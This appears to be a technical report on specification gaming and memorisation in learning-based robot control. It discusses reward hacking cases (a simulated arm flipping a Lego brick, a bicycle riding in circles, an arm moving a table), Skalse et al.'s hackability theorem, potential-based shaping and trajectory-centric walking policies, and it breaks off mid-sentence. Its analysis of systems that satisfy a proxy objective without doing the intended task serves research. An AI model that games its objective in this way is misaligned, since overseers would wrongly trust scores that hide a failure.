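# Specification gaming and memorisation in learning-based robot control

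## Objectives, shortcuts and memorisation in robot learning

In learning-based robot control, a computer program works out a robot's movements from recorded examples or trial and error, instead of an engineer writing them by hand. The engineer still has to supply an objective, usually a number for the program to raise or lower. Often there are several ways to do this, and the program finds one that nobody wanted. For example, a simulated arm that should stack a Lego brick earns its reward by flipping the brick over. Vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, sometimes replay a stored movement towards a place where the object no longer is. Researchers call the brick-flipping specification gaming, or reward hacking because the objective is a reward, but they disagree about what to call the replay. In both cases, engineers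 usually also treat the score as evidence that the robot can do its job, so they conclude that a faulty robot works.

### Two training objectives

A robot learns a policy, a rule that maps observations such as camera images and joint angles to actions such as joint targets and gripper commands. Today the policy is almost always a neural network. One attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

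In reinforcement learning the policy acts, a reward function scores what happens, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the scores go up. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) defines the objective as an expected sum of rewards, which written out term by term is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right].$$

$\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the network and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they define. The policy and the environment together produce the trajectory $\tau$, $T$ is the number of time steps, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over trajectories, needed because both the policy and the environment may behave randomly. Training searches for the $\theta$ that makes $J$ large. The formula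 gives no weight to anything the designer cares about that $r_t$ does not measure.

Behaviour cloning does without a reward. A person or another controller performs the task a number of times, and the network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ is the history of observations up to a given moment, $g$ is the task condition (a written instruction, say), and $a$ is the action, or short run of actions, that the demonstrator took. The term $\pi_\theta(a \mid h,g)$ is the probability the policy assigns to that action. The higher the probability, the lower the loss. For a policy that outputs a single action and no probabilities, engineers use a distance between the predicted and the recorded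 action instead.

$J$ averages over trajectories that the policy itself produces, whereas $\mathcal{L}_{BC}$ averages over trajectories that somebody else produced. A cloned policy that misses a cup by a few millimetres then receives a camera image unlike any in the demonstrations, and its next action may be worse. For this reason, according to *Physical AI*, low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot runs on its own. The survey cites robomimic, a comparison of six algorithms on eight manipulation tasks, in which low error on held-out demonstrations did not guarantee task completion. The survey also states that every source of reward can omit relevant conditions or introduce errors that a policy can exploit.

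### What a specification contains

The standard definition of specification gaming comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), who describe it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then, and they compare the agents to a pupil who copies homework to get the right answers. They define a task specification broadly, to include the reward function, any auxiliary rewards and the training environment. For robots, it makes sense to add the demonstrations and the final test, because these also determine what counts as success. Any of these five parts can fail even if the other four are sound.

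Designers usually build a robot's reward as a sum of terms, such as a bonus for tracking a target speed and penalties for effort and collisions. If a condition has no term, nothing in the reward discourages the robot from violating it. Adding terms can also cause problems. In a boat-racing game that Krakovna and colleagues describe, designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the agent went round in circles hitting the same blocks forever. Intermediate rewards of this kind, known as shaping rewards, leave the best policy unchanged if they are potential-based. Roughly, this means they must equal the change in some quantity assigned to each state, so that a closed loop earns nothing.

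Success at some tasks is hard to define with a formula but easy to recognise. For these tasks, designers rely on a person or a reward model, a network that learns from people's judgements, to score success. The scores depend only on what is visible, so a robot can score well by merely appearing to succeed. For example, one simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked like it was grasping the object.

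The simulator is also part of the specification, since most reinforcement learning for robots takes place in one. A simulated walker in the DeepMind collection hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues regard the software bug that allowed this as incidental. In their view, the underlying fault is an assumption about physics that the designer made without noticing, and tasks outside simulators rest on unnoticed assumptions too.

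A network can learn the wrong rule from correctly labelled data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions rather than the shapes, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network had no way to determine which one the experimenters intended. Similarly, demonstrations in which the cup always stands to the left of the plate don't establish whether a robot should identify the cup by its appearance or its position.

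If the final test uses scenes from the same source as the training scenes, it cannot expose a rule that works only on scenes from that source. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a lookup table would reproduce a dataset's labels just as well as a network, and that reproducing the labels was not the goal.

Whether a behaviour counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer intended, which is not part of the specification. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to distinguish undesirable tricks from admirable ones, such as the move by the program AlphaGo that startled Go experts in its match against Lee Sedol. They also expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm may find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

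### When a proxy reward can be hacked

For rewards, at least, there is a precise account of what it means for a specification to be open to gaming. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, on which training actually runs. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under one of them and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the other. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

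$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no two policies allow this, the pair is unhackable. A pair can still be unhackable if the proxy scores two policies equally and the true reward does not.

In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and the return is the sum of the rewards for those rooms. If the owner values all three rooms equally, the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The table gives the returns under this reward and under two proxies, one with a reward only for the attic and one with rewards for the attic and the bedroom.

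| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, while the owner prefers having the two rooms clean (2 against 1). The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable even though it gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen. It leaves out only one room, so a policy that cleans more rooms never scores lower on it than a policy that cleans fewer.

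A proxy that leaves out detail can fail as easily as one that leaves out rooms. If the true values are [1, 1.5, 2] and the robot optimises the rounded proxy [1, 1, 1], the pair is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead of 2, the pair becomes hackable, because the kitchen alone is now worth more than the other two rooms together (3 against 2.5), while the proxy still scores it at 1 and them at 2. A designer who did not know the true values to within that margin could not tell whether the pair was hackable.

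So far the robot has either cleaned a room or not. If it can also act at random, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is no longer safe. A robot that tosses a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, has an expected return of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The first robot therefore scores higher than the second under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

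This is an instance of the main theorem. Skalse and colleagues consider finite Markov decision processes, meaning environments with finitely many states and actions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Write $F^\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. The return is then a weighted sum of these counts:

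$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

A policy thus becomes a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, and a reward function becomes a direction in which value rises. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. If the set of policies has volume, a small enough step of this kind from a point inside the set lands on another policy in the set, and those two policies make the pair of reward functions hackable. The theorem states that on any such set two non-constant reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. (The paper's abstract leaves out the case of identical ranking and requires one of the two to be constant.) The set of all policies that may act at random has volume. The set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return and the set of nearly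 deterministic policies also have volume, so the theorem still applies under these two natural restrictions.

When the set of policies is finite, by contrast, and the policies do not all behave alike, every true reward has at least one proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not merely a copy of the true ranking. The eight deterministic policies of the cleaning robot form such a set. The proxy's ranking may have to stay close to the true one, though. In an environment with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 24 ways to order them, of which 12 correspond to some reward function. For each of those 12, a simplified reward can make exactly one pair of policies tie, because a tie among three makes the reward constant.

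Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach them. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. A dishwashing agent that solved climate change instead would score badly on dishes and well on human values, but no one expects training to produce one. Skalse and colleagues add that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. In an earlier experimental study that they cite, by Pan and colleagues, optimising a hand-built proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover a real arm, which moves through a continuum of positions, though nothing in the argument from volume suggests that a continuum would help. It does imply that a proxy can't be certified as safe under unlimited optimisation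 just because it looks like a modest simplification. For learned rewards, Skalse and colleagues recommend using them to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment.

### How memorisation satisfies an objective

Skalse and colleagues mention imitation learning as one possible alternative to reward optimisation. A policy trained by behavioural cloning has no reward to hack, but it is still trained to minimise a loss, and it can do this easily by memorising the demonstrations.

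A lookup table that stores the demonstrator's action for every observation in the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ has zero prediction error on them, as long as no observation occurs twice with different actions. A policy that located the cup and computed a reach towards it could at best match this, and in practice would do slightly worse, because human demonstrations contain tremors and detours that a computed reach would leave out. The loss has no term for a cup in a new place, because $\mathcal{D}$ contains no such cup. Memorisation in this sense means storing training trajectories and reproducing them instead of computing actions that fit the present scene.

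Networks have ample capacity to memorise their training demonstrations. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, point out that a common type of robot policy learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations and typically has over 100 million parameters. They trained one on 30 cup positions and found that it reproduced its training movements almost exactly. Such a policy can still respond to its sensors. Open-loop control follows a fixed plan without sensing, while closed-loop control continually corrects the action using sensor readings. A policy that looks up a stored movement after every new image falls somewhere in between, because it reacts to the scene but only with movements from its training data.

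Reinforcement learning can memorise too, which is less obvious, since the agent generates its own data. A simulator is a fixed program, and its only source of variety is the random seed, the number that determines where, for instance, a target appears. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained agents on some seeds and tested them on 100 others. They measured the generalisation gap,

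$$E_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(s_i^{\text{train}}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} G(s_i^{\text{test}}),$$

where $G(s)$ is the total reward of an episode that starts from state $s$, and $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of training and test seeds. In a task where an arm throws a ball into a box, agents with very few training seeds did well on those and poorly on the rest. Five seeds were enough to bring the throwing to boxes in new places. When the experimenters put in five boxes, only one of them correct on each attempt, a gap remained even with 100 seeds.

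They also tested for memorisation directly. They divided the states into three groups and multiplied the reward in each group by a random factor between −1 and 1, fixed for each seed, so that part of the reward signal was noise with nothing general to learn. The throwing agent learned the noise when trained on one seed, but with 100 seeds it found the noise much harder to memorise and learned mostly from what was left of the real signal. These are small simulated tasks from 2018, so we can't infer from them how much today's robots memorise. The results do show that agents can memorise even when the reward is correct, and that harder tasks need more variety to discourage it.

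### Gaming, overfitting or the wrong goal

Roboticists mostly call memorisation overfitting. The survey *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the whole field as suffering from "evident overfitting" and treats generalisation as an unsolved problem. He et al. use the same word but regard the effect as beneficial when there are too few demonstrations to support anything better, because the robot can recall a good movement instead of generating a poor new one.

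Geirhos and colleagues define overfitting more narrowly. An overfitted rule succeeds on the training examples but fails on fresh examples from the same source, whereas a shortcut succeeds on both and fails only when conditions change. A robot arm that memorises could be overfitting or using a shortcut, depending on how far the test scenes differ from the training scenes. They also count reward hacking as a kind of shortcut learning, which puts the robot that replays and the robot that flips a brick in the same category.

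Many alignment researchers divide that family in two. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reserve the term specification gaming for cases where the feedback during training was incorrect. They use goal misgeneralisation for cases where the feedback was correct but compatible with several goals, and the system learned an unintended one. The usual illustration, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats, is a video-game agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training the coin always lies at the end of the level. When the experimenters move it, the agent still runs to the end, because it learned an unintended goal from a correct reward.

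An arm that replays recorded movements fits this category poorly. Shah and colleagues require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would bring the ability out. It must also behave as though it were competently pursuing some other goal, which excludes systems that simply break. An arm that closes its gripper smoothly on empty air has not obviously broken, but repeating a recording barely counts as pursuing a goal. An arm that has stored 30 reaches may also lack any general reaching ability that a little tuning could bring out.

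Others would draw the line elsewhere. *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that if the optimiser has worked properly, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is due to the objective. On that view, a loss computed on 30 cup positions is a bad specification of "pick up the cup", and the memorising policy fully satisfies it. *Outer vs inner misalignment* instead proposes classifying failures by their main cause, either incorrect training rewards or the learner's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to settle on some solutions over others. This works for the boat and the coin but is less helpful for the arm, where a different network or a richer set of demonstrations might each have prevented the failure, so neither the network nor the demonstrations can be singled out as the main cause.

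The disagreement over whether memorisation counts as specification gaming is largely about what "specification" covers. Memorisation exploits a gap in the specification if the term includes the data and the test, but not if it means only the reward or loss formula. Even *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which separates specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation, comes close to the broader definition, since it traces the first to an incorrect specification and the second to an underspecified one.

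This report uses the wider reading from here on. A specification is everything that defines success for the learner: the reward or loss, the data or simulator behind it, and the check that decides whether the task was done. Memorisation counts as specification gaming when the policy passes that check although the designer wanted it to respond to the scene. If memorisation makes the policy fail the check, it is plain overfitting. If the designer only ever wanted cups lifted from those 30 positions, memorisation is not a fault. This broad definition covers faults that need quite different repairs, such as correcting a reward or adding variety to a narrow dataset, so the discussion of each case has to identify which part of the specification was at fault.

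## A Lego-stacking reward earned by flipping the brick

The brick-flipping behaviour came from a fault in a single term of the reward. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one. The arm was modelled on the Jaco in their laboratory at DeepMind, which has six joints in the arm and three in the fingers. The policy received the joint angles and velocities and the exact positions of both bricks. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

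The obvious reward for this task pays 1 when one brick sits on the other and 0 otherwise. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Here it produced no learning at all, because an arm that moves at random almost never grasps a brick and sets it down on another, so the algorithm had no success to reinforce. Popov and colleagues therefore added shaping rewards for partial progress, which gave them five terms:

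| Term | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is stacked on the second | 1.00 |
| Smooth reach | Grows as the fingertips near the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Smooth approach | Grows as the grasped brick nears its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |

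With only the grasp and stack reward terms, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reach term made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it learned nothing beyond that. It learned the whole task only when the smooth terms were added too.

### The wrong reference point

The flip appears in one clause of the paper's discussion of reward design. In one version, the arm turned the brick over because the grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick". The detail that made the case famous, that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, comes from Irpan's (2018) retelling in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. Krakovna and colleagues give the same account in their 2020 post.

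The grasp term uses a brick's height above the table as a proxy for grasping, on the assumption that the brick can be 3 cm up only if the arm is holding it. Whether that is true depends on which point of the brick is used to measure the height. Let $h$ be the height of the brick itself, excluding the studs, and let "bottom face" mean the face that is at the bottom when the brick stands upright.

| Position of the brick | Height of bottom face | Height of centre | Height of top face |
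|---|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | $0$ | $h/2$ | $h$ |
| Upside down on the table | $h$ | $h/2$ | $0$ |
| Stacked on the other brick | $h$ | $3h/2$ | $2h$ |

A reward that depends only on the height of the brick's bottom face gives an overturned brick the same score as a stacked one. If the studs are included, the overturned brick scores slightly higher because it rests on them. Tipping a brick over takes one push, while stacking it takes a grasp, a lift and a precise descent. If the reward measured the height of the brick's centre instead, an overturned brick would score no more than an untouched one.

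The retellings do not quite fit the published numbers. A real Duplo brick is less than 2.5 cm tall even with its studs, so if the simulated bricks were life-size, the bottom face of an overturned one would rest below the 3 cm threshold. The faulty version may have used a lower threshold, or the arm may have collected the reward while the brick was still tumbling. Krakovna and colleagues write that the reward was for the height itself, whereas *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the DeepMind collection, describes a threshold. In both accounts, the arm earns the reward by flipping the brick.

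The same collection includes an earlier example from 2008, in which Krčah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. Their score was the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The creatures grew a long vertical pole and flipped over, which carried that block into the air without a jump.

Popov and colleagues' diagnosis implies that the reward should measure height from a point that does not rise when the brick turns over. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of the goal would require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top face of the blue brick. Either condition rules out the flip. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

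Popov and colleagues ran into two more failures while designing the reward. Sometimes the arm learned a grip from which it could not stack. Sometimes it held the brick and never stacked it, because it would lose the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. A life-size brick in its stacked position has both its bottom face and its centre below 3 cm, so the arm has to leave the rewarded zone to stack it, which would explain the second failure. The rewards evidently accrue at every step, since Popov and colleagues treat a total above 100 in a 150-step episode as a sign that a policy stacks reliably. Holding the brick for a whole episode earns at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5. Stacking therefore earns far more reward than holding, or than flipping if the flip also earns 0.25 a step. An algorithm that improves its policy by small changes can still get stuck, because the first changes toward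 stacking lower the score.

The flip was therefore a different kind of failure from the racing boat's, at least if the faulty version already included the full reward for stacking. Going in circles was the best policy under the boat's reward, while flipping the brick was only the easiest way for the arm to get some reward. Irpan considers poor local optima like the arm's much more common than reward hacking, a term he reserves for clever solutions that score higher than the intended one.

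Irpan sees two ways to fix such a reward. One is to make it sparse, which often teaches the robot nothing, and the other is to add more terms and do more tuning, which he calls "a very unfulfilling fight". He repeats a second-hand story about a simulated hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail. When it was rewarded for how deep the nail went, it punched the nail in with its own limbs. The researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

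Popov and colleagues also made the sparse reward work by changing where attempts began. They let a controller that could already do the task run for a random number of steps and started the learner from the state it had reached, so some attempts began close to success. The reward was 1 for stacking and nothing else, so the learner could no longer collect a grasp reward by flipping the brick. Every training run learned the task within a million steps, which took less than an hour on 16 simulated robots, whereas the shaped reward had needed up to ten times as many steps. The trained policies stacked the brick from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. This method requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already reach those states. A cruder version, in which some attempts began with the brick in the gripper, did not make the sparse reward work.

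### The bicycle that rode in circles

A shaping reward can also change which policy is best. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal and did not penalise it for moving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to the passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. *Specification Gaming Examples* places the circles around the goal instead, which cannot be quite right, since a bicycle on a circle centred on the goal never gets closer to it and would earn nothing.

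Suppose the rule gives one point for every metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal, and the bicycle starts 100 metres away. If it rides until it is 90 metres away and then circles back to the start, it earns 10 points for the approach and loses none for the retreat. Riding straight to the goal earns 100 points in total. Ten laps earn as much, and eleven earn more. If the rule also subtracts a point for every metre of retreat, each lap earns 10 − 10 = 0 points and circling has no advantage.

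Such loops also occur in physical robots. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a line-following robot that Vamplew built from Lego Mindstorms parts in 2004. It could turn left, turn right or drive forward, and was rewarded for staying on the track. It learned to move backwards along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track round a bend.

### Potential-based shaping

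Without discounting, charging for retreat is a case of potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged and gave its exact form:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ is the state before a step, $s'$ the state after it, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. For the bicycle, a natural choice is the negative of the distance to the goal. The robot trains on the original reward (the base reward) plus $F$.

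To see why this works, add up the discounted shaping rewards along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each state in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign as the end of a step and once with a minus sign as the start of the next, so only the two ends survive. If the task goes on forever, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If it ends, the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states explicitly. Otherwise the policy could gain by choosing where to finish. What remains is

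$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s_0)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected return under the base reward and $J'$ the expected return with shaping. The policy has no influence on where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. All policies keep their order, including the best one. This is also the condition that Skalse and colleagues' theorem imposes on a proxy that is safe for every policy that may act at random, with the base reward in the place of the true one.

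Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the bicycle's lap earns exactly zero shaping reward, since it ends at the potential where it began. Discounting makes this less obvious, because a bicycle can then earn points by standing still. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bicycle standing 100 metres from the goal earns $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$ point per step, for a discounted total of 100 over unlimited time. But a bicycle that rides from there to the goal, where the potential is zero, also collects a discounted total of 100 from shaping, so the base reward for arriving determines which behaviour scores higher.

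The factor $\gamma$ in front of $\Phi(s')$ is easy to leave out, but under discounting the terms of the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ don't cancel. They leave a bonus for time spent in states of high potential, so a robot can score well by lingering near the goal. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) and *Event2Reward* (2026), which use a learned estimate of task progress as the potential, both keep the factor for this kind of shaping.

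Ng and colleagues also proved that a shaping reward of any other form can change the best policy in some environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting. If the shaping rewards around some loop add up to more than zero, the best policy may be to go round it forever. If the rewards around every loop add up to zero, the total along a path depends only on where the path begins and ends. The total from a fixed reference state to any other state can then serve as that state's potential, which puts the shaping reward in the required form.

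Popov and colleagues' terms give reward for every step the brick spends in a rewarded position, so they do not have this form. If they had used the same amounts as potentials, with the sparse stacking reward as the base, lifting the brick would have added about 0.25 once, and dropping it would have subtracted about as much. The wrong reference point would have given an overturned brick too high a potential, but stacking would have stayed the best policy, because the theorem holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one.

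### What shaping cannot repair

The theorem concerns the best policy, and training may never find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from useful states. An arm with a flawed potential could still spend most of its training turning bricks over. Even a good potential may not help much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. The method's practical advantage was that results depended much less on the size of the shaping terms, which made the reward easier to tune. Many robot rewards still lack the guarantee, including those written by language models in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026).

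A more serious limit is that the theorem takes the base reward as given. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the constant drops out of the comparison:

$$J'(\pi) - J'(\pi') = J(\pi) - J(\pi').$$

If the wrong policy earns more than the right one under the base reward, it earns more by the same margin under the shaped reward. If the base reward for stacking had been the height of the brick's bottom face, no choice of $\Phi$ could have made the finished stack worth more than the overturned brick.

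An arm that moved a table shows the same limit in a task without shaping. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced simulated tasks for the Fetch arm, including FetchPush, in which the arm must push a box across a table to a target position. The reward is sparse, and the box counts as having arrived when it is within 5 cm of the target, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an arm that met this condition by moving the table with the box on it. The entry cites an issue that Chopra filed in 2018 in the public code repository of OpenAI Gym, the software that contained FetchPush, and lists Matthew Rahtz, a co-author of the DeepMind post, as the submitter. It is one sentence long and does not include how often the arm did this or whether anyone fixed the loophole, so it is evidence of little more than the loophole's existence.

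The training method probably helped the arm learn to move the box by bumping the table. The entry mentions hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the box's final position as if it had been the target. If the arm bumps the table and the box shifts by 10 cm, the attempt becomes a successful example of moving a box by 10 cm, and the reward does not distinguish it from a push.

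Irpan has a similar story from a friend, which is easy to confuse with this one. That arm had to reach a point above a table, and the program defined the point relative to the table, which was not anchored. The arm slammed into the table and knocked it over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm. The table therefore moved the target to the arm, rather than moving the box to the target as in FetchPush. Fixing the table to the simulated floor would prevent both without changing the reward formula. It would not help an arm at a real table on a smooth floor, where the designer would have to penalise moving the table or bolt the table down.

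## Walking rewards earned without using the sensors

The faulty brick reward and the movable table both let an arm earn reward for the wrong outcome. The standard simulated walking tasks reward roughly what the designers want, which is forward movement, but a robot can earn a good part of that reward by repeating one fixed movement without using its sensors.

### Why one rhythm can be enough

Most of these tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and researchers use them to compare learning algorithms. In a typical one, a flat two-legged figure has to walk to the right. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation, its reward at each step is

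$$r_t = 1 + \frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{0.008} - 0.001\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2.$$

The 1 is a bonus for not having fallen. The fraction is forward speed, since $x$ is the walker's position in metres and a step lasts 0.008 seconds. The last term penalises effort, but $a_t$ consists of six joint torques between −1 and 1, so the penalty never exceeds 0.006. Every episode starts with the walker upright, with a random shift of at most 0.005 in each position and velocity. Nothing pushes the walker during the episode, which ends after 1,000 steps (8 seconds), or earlier if the torso sinks below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than 1 radian.

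The simulator is deterministic, so the next state depends only on the present state and action. If every episode began in exactly the same state, the policy would go through the same sequence of states and actions each time. A recording of those actions would earn exactly as much as the policy, and no policy could beat the best recording. Walking is also repetitive, so the recording could be little more than one repeated stride.

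The small random shifts make it less certain that a fixed rhythm will work. A deviation from the recorded path soon disappears if it shrinks by 1% per step, but if it grows by 1% per step, it becomes less than three times as large in 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large in 1,000, and the walker falls. A fixed rhythm therefore works when the body tends to return to its stride by itself, or when the episode is short.

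### Policies that work only near their usual path

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tested how much computation six of these tasks require. They replaced the neural network with a linear policy, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. For the walker, which has 17 readings and six torques, this policy has 108 parameters. The linear policy scored 366 on the swimmer task, against 131 for a neural network, and came within 14% of the network on the other five. A slightly richer policy, which first passed the readings through a fixed layer of random sine waves, beat the network on five of the six. The network scores came from OpenAI's public results page, not from a side-by-side trial.

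A linear policy still reads its sensors at every step, so these scores alone don't show that the robots could walk without them. But the policies failed away from their usual path, which suggests they had learned something like a stored trajectory. The walker walked well when it started upright and close to its normal stride, but small pushes made it fall, and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back when the experimenters changed its heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues call such policies "trajectory centric", meaning they work well only in the narrow region they visited during training.

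The experimenters then widened that region. The walker started some episodes lying on the ground, and the swimmer and the four-legged ant started facing in random directions. The experimenters also stopped ending episodes when a robot fell, and they changed the rewards to match. The new walker reward, for example, was forward speed minus penalties for effort and for having the torso at the wrong height. After training, the one-legged hopper got up from the ground and hopped away.

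Robustness was measured by how far the walker and the hopper travelled when pushed for half a second, and how far the swimmer travelled when turned by up to 90 degrees either way. No agent had experienced such disturbances in training. Policies trained from varied starting states performed best. They outperformed even policies trained without early endings from the usual narrow range of starting states, so the advantage did not come merely from letting episodes continue after a fall.

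### Starting states as part of the objective

Popov and colleagues had moved the starting states of their Lego task closer to success so that the arm could learn at all. For the walkers, the choice of starting states affected what there was to learn. The quantity that training maximises is an average over them:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\left[V^\pi(s_0)\right].$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws the starting state $s_0$, and $V^\pi(s_0)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from that state. If two policies act identically in every state they reach from $\rho_0$, they have the same $J$, so training does not favour either one, even if only one could recover from a push. Ending the episode at a fall has a similar effect, because a policy can then never earn reward for standing up again. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that the researcher designs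 both the starting distribution and the reward. Both are assumptions about the world or prescriptions for behaviour.

A narrow distribution of starting points is sometimes the right one. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) describes training a humanoid to follow a motion taken from a video. Attempts first started at random points along the motion, so that the policy could practise every phase. A second round of training started every attempt at the first frame, because the finished policy would always have to begin there.

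Zhang and colleagues, whose throwing arm had memorised its training seeds, widened the starting states only at test time, by multiplying each one by a constant. They ran agents trained on different numbers of seeds. Scores in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. An agent trained on five seeds scored about −53 from the normal starting states, −54 when the multiplier was 20, and −65 when it was 100. An agent trained on one seed scored −101 even from the normal starting states. Training on a few varied starts thus made the agent much more tolerant of wider starting states, at least for throwing a ball.

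Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the agents' observations. At the highest noise level, the score of the agent trained on 100 seeds dropped from −50 to −94, while the single-seed agent's score dropped only from −99 to −115. The smaller drop is consistent with the single-seed agent having largely stopped using its observations, but its score also started lower and so had less room to fall. None of their tasks involved walking.

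### Oscillators against deep reinforcement learning

A more direct way to find out whether a walking task requires sensing is to enter a controller that has none. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, gave each joint $i$ a target angle that follows a sine wave:

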